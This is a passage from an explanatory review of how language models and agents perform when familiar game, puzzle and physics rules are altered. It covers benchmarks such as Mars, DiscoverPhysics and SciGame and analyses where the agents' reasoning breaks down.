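Familiar names may have affected some of the results. The version with both changes is the ordinary Stag Hunt, with its usual payoffs and names, so it is another default world. Only the version with new payoffs and old names gives a familiar game unfamiliar incentives. Mistral Large averaged 68 points in that version and 88 in the ordinary Stag Hunt, although the payoffs were identical. Sonnet 4 without thinking showed a similar difference, but DeepSeek R1 did not.

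### Opponents with a fixed strategy

Playing against a copy of itself makes a model's score depend on two sets of decisions. Georgousis and colleagues also used simple programs as opponents, including one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. In the usual game, a model can earn the maximum of 64 points against this opponent by always defecting, without noticing the pattern. In the altered game, the possible results are different:

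| Strategy against the alternating opponent | Usual game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 64 | 48 |
| Always cooperate | 40 | 56 |
| Make the same move as the opponent | 48 | 64 |

The clearest failure in the study, which a general habit of cooperating can't mask, came with the new payoffs and the old names. The eight models averaged between 46.5 and 52.1 points, all worse than a player who cooperated in every round and far worse than one who matched the opponent.

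The result still isn't pure evidence of a mistaken prior, because the prompt states the payoffs but not the opponent's strategy. The model has to infer from earlier rounds that the opponent is alternating between moves, which isn't necessary in the usual game. To isolate the effect of the new payoffs, a researcher could tell the model the opponent's next move and ask for the best reply.

Changing the rules can also distort a measurement, as results against another opponent show. This opponent plays its part in a single-round equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma it always defects, and most models adapt within a few rounds. Georgousis and colleagues report that models took much longer to understand this opponent in the altered game, often until the last few rounds. They counted a model as understanding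 its opponent from the first round after which it earned at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds.

In the altered game, however, this opponent appears to cooperate at random one-third of the time, which is also an equilibrium. Cooperating and defecting then both earn an expected 2⅔ points per round, or 42.7 over the game. The models averaged 42.8 with the basic, step-by-step and several-viewpoints prompts. If the opponent does play this way, no strategy could have earned more on average, and the late "understanding" reflects chance rather than a failure to adapt.

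### Rock–Paper–Scissors with a three-point win

The altered Rock–Paper–Scissors games have a similar difficulty. In one version, Georgousis and colleagues made Paper's win over Rock worth 3 points instead of 1. The loser always loses as many points as the winner gains. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the expected points for each move are

Rock: s − 3p

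Paper: 3r − s

Scissors: p − r

At equilibrium, the three expected payoffs must be equal, because otherwise a player could gain by using the best move more often. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, each payoff must be 0. This gives s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each player should choose Rock one-fifth of the time, Paper one-fifth and Scissors three-fifths.

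It is easy to guess the wrong answer. Winning with Paper earns the largest prize, which tempts both players to play it, but Scissors beats Paper. An opponent who always plays Paper can exploit a player who sticks to the usual one-third for each move, earning an average of two-thirds of a point per round, or 16 points over a 24-round game.

Georgousis and colleagues found that many models still chose each move about one-third of the time, as in the usual game. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 adapted better than the others and scored more against opponents with exploitable patterns. When two language models played each other, scores stayed near zero. This is little evidence of whether either had adapted, because two players who both ignore the new payoffs also average zero.

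Another version kept the payoffs but reversed which move wins, so that Scissors beats Rock, Rock beats Paper and Paper beats Scissors. The best random strategy is still to play each move one-third of the time, so a model that overlooked the reversal would do worse only when it tried to predict its opponent. If it expected Rock, for example, it would choose Paper and lose. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 remained fairly stable in this version, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became less consistent. The models, including some with thinking turned on, had the most trouble when both the winning moves and the payoffs changed.

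In all these games, the researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens, which left little room for written analysis before a move, even when the prompt asked for it. The comparison between prompts is therefore a weak test of whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

### Games written in formal logic

Models look much more capable when they only have to follow the rules. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, including chess, checkers, a Pac-Man game and a Rubik's cube. The rules were in Game Description Language, a logical notation in which each rule lists the conditions under which a fact is true. Anything the rules don't imply counts as false, so a piece that isn't moved vanishes on the next turn unless a rule keeps it in place.

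The models had to give the complete state of the game after one move, list all legal moves, or give the state after five moves from the start. In the hardest task, they also had to choose the five moves, which only needed to be legal. A program that exactly runs the rules checked the answers. The table shows the share of completely correct answers, averaged over all 35 games.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
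|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| All legal moves | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| State after five given moves | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Five chosen moves and the final state | 65% | 47% | 35% | 10% |

Three of the four models followed single moves well, but all four did worse over longer sequences. An accumulation of small errors can account for much of this drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% of single moves right and 73% of five-move sequences. A model with a 95.6% chance of getting each move right would get about 80% of five-move sequences right if it never recovered from a mistake. A long game can therefore go wrong even when a model understands every rule.

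Świechowski and colleagues also replaced the names in the rules to see how much the models relied on words such as "capture" or "rook". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on five moves fell from 73% to 64% with random strings of letters and digits, and to 52% with ordinary words unrelated to the game. The researchers suggest that ordinary words caused confusion because their meanings conflicted with their roles in the game.

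The paper calls the overall decline mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with random strings but not GPT-OSS 120B's, which fell from 39% to 8% with random strings and to about 1% with unrelated words. Unfamiliar names also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more in longer sequences. With generic labels such as "term1", its score was about 9 percentage points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

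Most of these games follow their normal rules, so their rules don't conflict with the prior. A trading game called *farmers* is an accidental exception. Its written rules omit a rule that a reader would expect, that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind already held. The game works without that rule, but the models applied it anyway and gave the wrong state. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. Like the models in atomic chess, it could identify what the written rules implied when asked, but its answers in the game followed a different rule.

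The models made other mistakes that could come from filling in familiar behaviour. In some versions of checkers, the rules mention the white squares only in the starting position, so under a strict reading they disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them. In a game that allows movement only up, down, left and right, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The researchers think the diagonal moves may have a different cause, because the rule defining adjacent squares appears separately from the rule for moving.

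### Following a rule and choosing with it

Results from the formal games and atomic chess differ mainly because the tasks require different things of the model. In the formal games, a model has to report the result of a given move or make any legal move. In atomic chess, it has to compare many possible moves, consider the opponent's replies and choose well. The payoff games require almost no simulation, since the prompt gives the result of every combination of moves, but the model has to recalculate which move is best and predict what another player will do.

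A model can therefore follow a rule correctly and still choose badly under it. In the constructed chess position, a model could describe exactly what remains on the board after the queens explode but fail to look for White's winning move. Unpropagated refutation is an extreme case, in which the model finds the reply that makes its move a mistake but still chooses the move.

The studies can be compared only loosely because they used different models, prompts and notations. Chess was also one of the hardest of the formal games. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state after one chess move 85% of the time, but a complete list of legal moves only 15% of the time. Some errors in atomic chess may therefore come from overlooking legal moves rather than from preferring familiar ones. To find where a model starts to fail, researchers could give it a set of atomic chess positions and ask, for each one,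 for the result of a named move, then all legal moves, and finally the best move.

The newest models in these three studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both tested in atomic chess. The studies of payoff games and formal games tested older models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) provides the closest evidence on slightly newer models. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and three other models on open-ended "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six models scored well below perfect. The models had to explain the consequences of a changed premise rather than choose an action, so the results don't show whether the newer models would still play a move they had just refuted.

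## Agents that must discover the altered rules

An agent that isn't told the altered rule has to act, notice an unexpected result, infer a rule from it, and use that rule. If stone yields diamonds, for example, the agent has to hit a stone with bare hands, see the diamond in its inventory, conclude that every stone yields one, and go to a stone the next time it needs diamonds.

A low score doesn't show which of the four steps failed. An agent that completes each step 70% of the time, independently of the others, completes all four only 24% of the time. To find the weak step, researchers can give the agent the results of some steps and measure how much its score improves, or read its written reasoning to see where it went wrong.

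### How Mars alters Crafter

Tang and colleagues generate the worlds of *Mars* by changing Crafter's terrain, survival settings and task dependencies. The terrain changes affect where materials lie and what happens to a player who walks on them, so trees may grow beside sand instead of grass, and lava may be safe to cross. For survival, a program randomly sets whether cows, zombies, skeletons and plants are edible, whether they move, shoot or chase the player, and how eating or drinking affects the player's health, food and drink levels.

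Task dependencies determine how players get materials and make things. The program sets which tool each material requires, what item it yields and what it leaves behind. In the strongest version, it shuffles the items, so a block that looks like coal may yield stone. A milder version changes only what trees and grass yield. The program also changes which materials burn. Players can build a table from any material, but a furnace only from one that doesn't burn. Pickaxes and swords keep their usual ingredients.

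Tang and colleagues check that the player can finish each world. They look for circular requirements in the rules and for materials the player can't reach on the map. If diamonds surrounded all the stone, and mining diamonds required stone, the player could never get either. They then simulate the whole game to confirm that the world holds enough of each material, including whatever mining leaves behind. The rules also have to balance, so if cows injure the player, something else, such as eating a zombie, must restore health. Mars adds no new objects and keeps Crafter's 22 achievements.

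Tang and colleagues also asked skilled Crafter players to try the seven worlds used in their experiments. After five games of practice, these players earned rewards of 16 to 18, mostly from the 22 achievements, which are worth 1 point each. These players too were used to Crafter's normal rules, so people can overcome the expectations those rules create within a few games.

### Scores in the seven worlds

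Of the seven worlds, three each change one of terrain, survival or dependencies, three change two of these, and one changes all three. The language-model agents all used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which received the game as text. The simplest, ReAct, writes brief reasoning before each action and keeps no record of earlier games. The skill-library agent plans several steps ahead and saves plans that worked. Induction from reflection, which Tang and colleagues designed, adds written rules to the skill-library agent. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program with no language model, for a million steps in each world. The table gives average rewards.

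| Change to Crafter | ReAct | Skill library | Induction from reflection | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and dependencies | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
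| All three | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Each figure for a language-model agent is an average of only nine trials, which often differed by 2 or 3 points, so ReAct's fall from 7.7 to 7.4 with new terrain is too small to show a real effect. The fall to 5.0 with new dependencies is probably real, and the fall to 0.7 with all three changes certainly is. But each row comes from a single world, and another world with different survival rules might be much harder.

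DreamerV3 has no common-sense prior from text, so it is a useful check on how hard the worlds themselves are. With all three changes, its reward fell by more than half and its overall score fell from 14.2% to 4.0%, so part of the language-model agents' collapse there may reflect a harder game. The overall score averages the success rates for the 22 achievements on a logarithmic scale, which favours breadth. An agent that unlocks half the achievements in every game and never the others scores about 9%, while one that unlocks every achievement in half its games scores 50%.

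That explanation doesn't work for the world with new survival rules and dependencies. DreamerV3 scored 15.9% there, slightly higher than in the default world, while ReAct's score fell from 8.0% to 1.3%. A learner with enough practice could evidently do well in this world, so its rules alone can't explain ReAct's drop.

Tang and colleagues then gave ReAct the rules of the same world, which raised its score from 1.3% to 9.2% and its reward from 1.5 to 4.9. In the default world, with that world's rules, it scored 11.6% and earned a reward of 7.9. Supplying the rules in both worlds cut the difference in reward between them from 6.2 points to 3.0. About half of the original difference came from not having the rules, and the rest from trouble applying them or from the game itself. Some of the improvement may also be due to memory. ReAct saw only its last 10 steps or 3,896 tokens of history, so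 it could discover a rule and then lose it, whereas rules in the prompt stay there.

When Tang and colleagues put Crafter's usual rules in the prompt, ReAct's reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8 in the world with new dependencies, where those rules were wrong. In the default world, its reward hardly changed, probably because GPT-4 already knew most of the rules. It had correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter. An agent may be able to overcome an expectation it holds only from training, but find this much harder when its prompt repeats that expectation as fact.

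Mars also includes a rare test of a language model as an evaluator in altered worlds. Tang and colleagues trained a policy with Du and colleagues' method, in which a language model suggests goals and the policy earns rewards for reaching them. The policy earned 5.0 in the default world, 3.3 with new dependencies and 1.0 with all three changes. The researchers would have needed to train the same policy without the suggestions in each world to find out how much of this fall came from bad suggestions.

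### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' written reasoning shows failures at every step. In one world, mining a diamond with bare hands yields coal. The agent usually didn't try this, because in the normal game mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. When it did mine one by accident and received coal, it still wrote down the usual rule, "Interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond."

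In another game, the agent's drink level had fallen to 1 out of 9, and it kept trying to drink from a block of water, although drinking in that world required a sapling. The agent repeatedly noted that nothing had changed but never suggested a cause. A third agent worked out that a table required two diamonds, but then planned to dig up grass for wood to build one. Like the models that refuted a move in atomic chess and then played it, this agent reached the right conclusion but didn't use it.

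Agents can discover some altered rules with almost no reasoning. In the world with new dependencies, the skill-library agent collected diamonds more often than in the default world, because it could mine them by hand and was likely to do so by chance. It still seldom placed a table, which required collecting two diamonds and using them in place of the usual wood.

Saving successful plans made the agent perform worse in that world. Wood came from grass, but the agent's plan for getting wood was to find a tree and mine it. While carrying out the plan, the agent accidentally mined grass and received wood. The plan had succeeded, so the program saved it with the tree still in it. From then on, whenever the agent needed wood, it followed the saved plan and looked for a tree. The program didn't save failed plans, so the memory held no evidence of the mistake. This agent earned 1.5, far less than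 ReAct, which had no such memory.

A saved plan records what the agent meant to do, not what caused the result, and it can succeed again just because the same situation recurs. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses 20 games with hidden rules, some deliberately contrary to common game knowledge, to distinguish learning a rule from repeating a plan that worked. Ten games repeat the same situation every time. The other ten change what the player sees but keep the rule, so a memorized series of moves is not enough.

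In induction from reflection, GPT-4 looks back after each subgoal and writes down the game rules it infers from what happened, which the agent can then read when it plans. After five games, GPT-4 graded at most 68% of these written rules as correct and found that they covered only about 28% of the world's true rules. The 68% overstates what the agent learned, because the list included obvious statements, such as that the player can move left on a path. The agent found terrain rules most easily and dependency rules least easily.

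In the world with new dependencies, the written rules raised the reward from the skill library's 1.5 to 5.6. But ReAct earned 5.0 with neither saved plans nor written rules, so the written rules mainly offset the harm from the saved plans. With all three changes, the written rules hardly helped.

### Turning discovered rules into code

A language model can ignore written rules. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned the rules into short programs that the model can't overrule. They used the same Mars worlds, again with GPT-4 and five learning games.

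In their agent, a language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and a program compares the predictions with what happened. The language model then proposes rules from the record of play and converts them into Python functions. A selection step keeps the functions that correct the most wrong predictions. Before the agent acts, the functions check its choice. If their result differs from the language model's prediction, it replaces the prediction, and the agent receives a reason and a suggestion for a better action. The agent also builds a list of what each item requires and a map of what it has seen.

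This design does some of the model's work in both noticing a rule and using it. A test with some parts removed suggests that using the rules matters a good deal. The basic agent averaged 3.6. Adding the learned knowledge to its prompt raised this to 5.5, and using the knowledge to check the agent's actions raised it to 6.7. Doing both gave 6.3, so adding the knowledge to the prompt brought no benefit beyond that of checking actions.

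Over the seven altered worlds, the full agent averaged 6.7, compared with 5.5 for induction from reflection. Most of this gain came from the world with new survival rules, where the full agent earned 13.8 and induction from reflection earned 7.7. In the other six worlds, the averages were 5.5 and 5.1. The full agent did worse than induction from reflection when terrain changed along with either survival rules or dependencies, and it earned only 1.3 with all three changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit particular mechanisms and don't capture more complicated combinations.

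Another reason may be how the agent looks for surprises. It predicts only whether an action will succeed and assumes that success has a known result. This assumption is reasonable for placing a table, but if mining a diamond yields coal, the action can count as a success and still have an unexpected result. The check is therefore better at finding changes in what an action requires than in what it produces.

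Old expectations can also get into the code. One published function checks whether the player has a wooden pickaxe "or a better tool" for mining stone, and it calls a language model to decide which tools count as better. In a world where stone requires a sapling, the model's output would still follow the usual ranking of tools.

After learning, the programs could correct 92.3% of a set of the language model's wrong predictions. The agent had learned a lot about which actions would work, yet it still played badly in the hardest worlds. Knowing that an action will fail saves the agent a move, but it still has to think of an unusual action to try.

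### Laws of motion in invented worlds

Scientific experiments can be used to study that choice more directly, because the agent decides what to test without also having to find food or avoid zombies. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds with non-standard physics. In one, a force alternates between attractive and repulsive over time. Others contain invisible particles, an extra dimension or a constant drift in one direction.

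The agent places particles in the world, chooses their starting speeds and other properties, and asks for measurements at certain times. The simulator returns their positions and velocities with some random error. The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments and can ask a program to fit the constants in a proposed law. At the end it must explain the physics in words and write a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the agent must keep its prediction error below 10%, after adjusting for how much the particles move, and score at least 9 out of 10 on its explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the explanations using a marking scheme written by people.

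Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models, passing 26.4% of worlds in a single attempt and 50.0% when it needed only one success in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5% and 9.1%, and four models never passed a world. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at default settings, so more reasoning might have improved their results.

To test whether agents choose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues replaced the agents' chosen starting positions with random ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own choices, while the open models did about equally well either way. Opus 4.7 continued to improve as the number of rounds rose to 16. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, although its predictions became more accurate. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

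Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the changing force show how an early guess can lead a model to miss the evidence against it. Both began with similar experiments. In the successful run, the model saw the particles' speeds rise and fall, measured them over a longer period and found the pattern. In the other, it guessed from the early motion that the force was steady and fell off as 1/r, where r is the distance. This guess led it to measure over even shorter periods, in which the change was too small to see, and it confidently submitted the steady force after five rounds. Similarly, a Crafter player who expects to need a pickaxe doesn't try hitting a diamond by hand.

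Wiemann and colleagues examined every run in their 11 publicly released worlds where the predictions weren't accurate enough, and looked for the main cause of each failure. There were 30 such runs for Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Missed the signal in the data | 1 | 0 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong conclusion | 10 | 5 |
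| Found a contradiction but didn't act on it | 8 | 2 |
| Had the right idea but wrote faulty code | 8 | 8 |

Far more of the 50 failures came from explaining away evidence or not responding to it than from missing a signal already in the data, which happened only once. In a world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 measured accelerations 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent in each of two runs found signs that the particles differed, then dismissed them as overfitting, meaning chance patterns in the data.

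This pattern fits an earlier study, cited by Wiemann and colleagues, in which Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

The table needs some caution because Opus 4.7 sorted the runs itself and had to choose a single cause for each. The table also has no row for poorly chosen experiments. When the researchers sorted the same runs by missing skill, the skill Opus 4.7 most often lacked was designing experiments that could tell two hypotheses apart. This accounted for 8 of its 30 failures, but only 1 of GPT-5.5's 20.

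Agents can fail for reasons other than a mistaken expectation. One of the public worlds uses an inverse-square force, like the one between electric charges. GPT-5.5 found the right force in four of five runs, but its code then failed on a test particle that passed straight through the centre. A low pass rate in a strange world may therefore be partly due to errors that would also occur in an ordinary one, and there may be many of them.

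Grading can also cause failures. In a world with a "fractional" force law, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, but its explanation got 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional operator, the unusual mathematical rule behind the force. In two dimensions, this operator with exponent one-half gives exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Wiemann and colleagues give the same constant for this world, so Qwen3.5 seems to have found the right force.

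### Revising after a correction

An agent may dismiss a contradiction because it did not recognize it or because it is bad at revising its beliefs. The 474-game benchmark in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* isolates the second problem with a measure called counterfactual revision, in which the game gives the agent one false observation and openly corrects it on the next turn.

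Suppose the agent has to find a hidden number from 1 to 6. It asks whether the number is odd, and the game wrongly answers no. The agent rules out 1, 3 and 5. When the correction arrives, it has to bring those three numbers back, rule out 2, 4 and 6, and drop anything else it had concluded from the false answer. An agent that keeps guessing even numbers has failed to revise, even though it didn't have to notice the mistake on its own.

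Despite its name, the counterfactual revision test leaves the game's rules unchanged. The false belief is only one turn old, and a game message explicitly corrects it. In Mars, the false belief comes from training, and the only correction is an unexpected item in the inventory. An agent could therefore do well on counterfactual revision and still return to trees for wood in Mars after they yield something else.

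### Unfamiliar rules and contradicted expectations

A rule can be new to an agent without contradicting anything it expects. If a purple square opens a gate in a game, the agent still has a lot to learn, but it has few expectations to unlearn and no particular reason to avoid the square. If a key in the same game locks the player in and a rock opens the gate, the agent starts with a plan to use the key, which keeps it away from the rock. It may also need more evidence before it gives up its first explanation.

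*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a test that removes helpful expectations without adding misleading ones. It contains 97 physics problems, in which an agent has a limited number of experiments to find the equation that links some quantities to a result. At level 1, the agent gets a description of the situation, an explanation of each quantity and ordinary names such as m for mass. Level 2 removes the description of the situation, and level 3 also removes the explanations. Level 4 also replaces the names with labels such as var_1.

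The equation stays the same at all four levels, so the mathematics doesn't get harder. For a pendulum, an agent that reads "length" and "gravity" can recall the textbook formula, while one that sees only numbered variables has to change them and observe the result. Chen and colleagues count a task as solved when the proposed equation is equivalent to the true one. The difference in tasks solved between levels 1 and 4 therefore measures how much the words help. A researcher could measure how much the words can mislead by adding a fifth level that swaps the variables' names, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did with the meanings of programming symbols.

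*SciGame* (2026) tests contradicted expectations by comparing how well models discover real scientific laws and altered versions of them. Its tasks are divided into historical and temporal, apparently meaning long-established laws and more recent ones. Given four observations, nine language models found on average 58.6% of the original historical laws and 21.3% of the original temporal ones. When the laws were altered, the models found none of the historical ones and 8.9% of the temporal ones. This pattern would be expected if familiarity with a law made changes to it harder to accept.

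Too little evidence could also explain part of this result. A model that recalls the usual form of a law needs only enough data to set its constants, and four observations may be enough. When the form is altered, many equations may fit the same four points, so even a model with no misleading expectation might fail. *SciGame* therefore also has an adaptive version, in which the best model found 16.7% of the altered temporal laws but only 1.7% of the altered historical ones. The adaptive version did not help every model. On the temporal laws, GPT-6 Astra rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

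Some current agents do very well when the rules are merely unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on coloured grids in which players must discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. *Memento 3* (2026) reports a perfect score on the benchmark's 25 public games for an agent that writes its idea of the rules both in ordinary language and as a program. The agent finished all 25 in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human baseline of 17,135. Four other systems in the same comparison finished between 3 and 20 games. The developers reported these results themselves, and they could have studied the public games while building the agent. The agent must choose its actions well to need so few, but these games contain no familiar object that misleads it, as the tree does in Crafter.

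## What failures and successes show about reasoning and recall

When a model's score drops after a rule change, a researcher has to make four assumptions to conclude that the model had been recalling the familiar version of the task: the altered cases are no harder for a player who works from the rules, the model understood the new rule, a player who understood it would act on it, and the model had no good reason to keep expecting the old one. If all four are true, some of the model's success under the original rules came from something that works only under those rules.

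A model that fails when the rules change is not necessarily recalling stored answers. A child who has learned to carry whenever a column passes 9 can add new numbers but will still get sums in base 9 wrong. Wu and colleagues allow for this when they conclude that models often rely on "narrow, non-transferable procedures". "Recall" is therefore a loose word for anything tied to the default rules, from a memorized chess opening to a method that is otherwise general.

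### When the altered task is harder

Scores can fall sharply even when the rules stay the same. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count how often certain words occurred in a passage. In passages of a few hundred words, OpenAI's o1 almost always counted the occurrences of six words correctly at least once in five tries. With three or more words and passages of at least 2,000 words, its accuracy fell below 40%. The longer passages added steps where the model could make a mistake, without requiring deeper reasoning.

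Matching two tasks exactly for difficulty is hard, so Malek and colleagues also tried making the altered version easier. One of their puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to end up one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of 3. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

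Malek and colleagues then changed 13 to 15. There are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so they can pair off, and the answer is obviously yes. A model that repeats the well-known argument will still answer no.

The researchers made 97 familiar puzzles trivial in this way. The models did well on the hard originals and poorly on the easy versions, so greater difficulty can't explain the failures. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same easy logic and a new story, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these than on the easy puzzles in their original wording. This suggests that the models could often do the reasoning, but the familiar wording interfered. Their written answers also suggest this, because they often reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle.

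The chameleon example changes a starting number rather than a rule, and the new stories also changed some numbers, so the comparison is imperfect. But the design would suit altered-rule games well. If the only change to Crafter were that players could collect diamonds with bare hands, added difficulty couldn't explain why a model that knew the rule scored lower.

When no easier version exists, the share of errors that follow the default rule helps to separate reliance on that rule from extra difficulty.

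### When the model misreads the rule or fails to use it

A model that has misread the altered rule may be reasoning well about the wrong game. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, though not necessarily a failure at the altered task. Comprehension checks are meant to detect misreading, and they are most useful when compared with the model's actions case by case. Suppose a model picks the default-rule action in 30 of 100 prior-conflict cases. If it also got the comprehension question wrong in 27 of those 30, misreading explains most of the default-rule choices, but if it answered the question correctly in 27 of them, misreading explains very few.

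A model can also understand the rule without using it to choose a move, as in the atomic chess games where models played a capture they had just refuted. Calling this recall is only partly right, because the model also did the reasoning.

A researcher could measure how much a model loses by not choosing the move it rated highest. The model would rate several moves under the altered rule and then pick one, while a simple program picked the highest-rated move from the same list. If the model's own choices reduce its chance of winning by 20 percentage points on average and the program's choices reduce it by 8, then 12 points come from the model not following its own ratings. The other 8 come from bad ratings or from good moves missing from the list. Running the same test under ordinary rules would show whether the altered rule contributes to the 12-point loss.

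### When trusting the old rule is reasonable

Early mistakes are more excusable when an agent has to discover the altered rule. Mining stone yields stone in almost every game, so a sensible player should want some evidence before expecting anything else.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that stone yields stone rather than diamonds. It hits a stone, and a diamond appears in its inventory. Under the new rule, it would see this 95% of the time. Under the old rule, it would see it 5% of the time, perhaps because it misread the inventory or had picked up the diamond somewhere else. The observation therefore favours the new rule by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by 19 for each such observation, so after n of them

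odds for the new rule = 19ⁿ / 99

| Contrary observations | Odds for the new rule | Belief in the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 19 to 99 | 16% |
| 2 | 361 to 99 | 78% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 99 | 99% |

After one surprising diamond, the old rule is still more likely to be true, so an agent that goes back to looking for a pickaxe hasn't reasoned badly, but it would be reasoning badly if it did so after three. The multiplication assumes the observations are independent, so three diamonds would count for less if they could all come from the same misreading of the screen.

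The number of observations matters, not the time spent playing. An agent that has played for 1,000 steps without hitting a stone correctly keeps its belief at 1%. Likewise, an evaluator that never sees outcomes could penalize the right action for a whole training run without ignoring any evidence.

Trying something can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to work. If a diamond is worth 1 point and hitting a stone loses less than 0.01 points, one try is worthwhile on average even if the agent sees only a 1% chance of getting a diamond. An agent that passes hundreds of stones without touching one may therefore be exploring badly, even if its beliefs are sensible.

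A trusted statement of the rule should change belief faster than observation does. If false statements are so rare that the sentence "stone yields diamonds" favours the new rule by 999 to 1, reading it raises belief in that rule from 1% to 91%. Seeing stone yield one diamond then raises it above 99%. Even this update is too cautious in most tests, because the prompt defines the game rather than reporting on it. A model might still suspect a typing error, as a reader might with the trading game whose written rules left out a rule everyone would expect. A researcher can check by adding to the prompt that the change is deliberate. If the model then stops returning to the old rule, doubt about the prompt was probably the cause.

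Persistent errors have two possible causes of their own, an extremely strong prior and too little weight on the evidence. Taking logarithms separates them:

ln(odds) = −ln 99 + n · ln 19

This is a straight line on a graph of log odds against observations. Its starting height gives the prior, and its slope gives the weight of each observation. Suppose a model's option probability for the new rule is only 10% after five surprising diamonds. Either it began with odds of about 22 million to 1 against the rule, or it treated each diamond as favouring the rule by only about 1.6 to 1. Measuring the probability after every observation would show which explanation is right. In one of the *Mars* worlds, supplying the rules closed only about half of the gap with ordinary Crafter, so not knowing the rules can't explain all of an agent's trouble in that world.

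### How people cope

People can reason, so their results show how much of a slowdown to expect from a player who can. Dubey and colleagues redrew the objects in their platform game and also changed how some things worked. In one version, the ladders looked normal, but players had to press the up key and then alternate between right and left to climb them. Players took 3.6 minutes and died 6 times on average, compared with 1.8 minutes and 3.3 deaths in the original game. Reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about 3 minutes. In the version where deadly things looked like coins and ice cream, players died 13.7 times on average.

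The timing of the delays is as informative as their length. When background textures hid which surfaces could be stood on or climbed, players were slow at first but sped up once they had learned what each texture meant. When every platform and ladder also had a different texture, players stayed slow to the end because what they learned about one platform didn't help with the next. So even players who stay slow may be able to learn, if the game gives them no way to generalise.

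Logic problems show a similar effect without a game. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models problems with the same logical form but different content. One argument is that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, therefore some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the transparent gems could all be gems other than diamonds. In a 1983 study they cite, people wrongly accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

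The preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, first posted in 2022 and later revised, reports that the researchers recruited 625 people, who each answered one question of each of three types. They then recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus for getting the hardest one right. The models included Chinchilla, several versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded.

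On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models. On arguments like the one about diamonds, both groups did better when logic and belief agreed, and they often labeled an argument valid just because its conclusion was believable.

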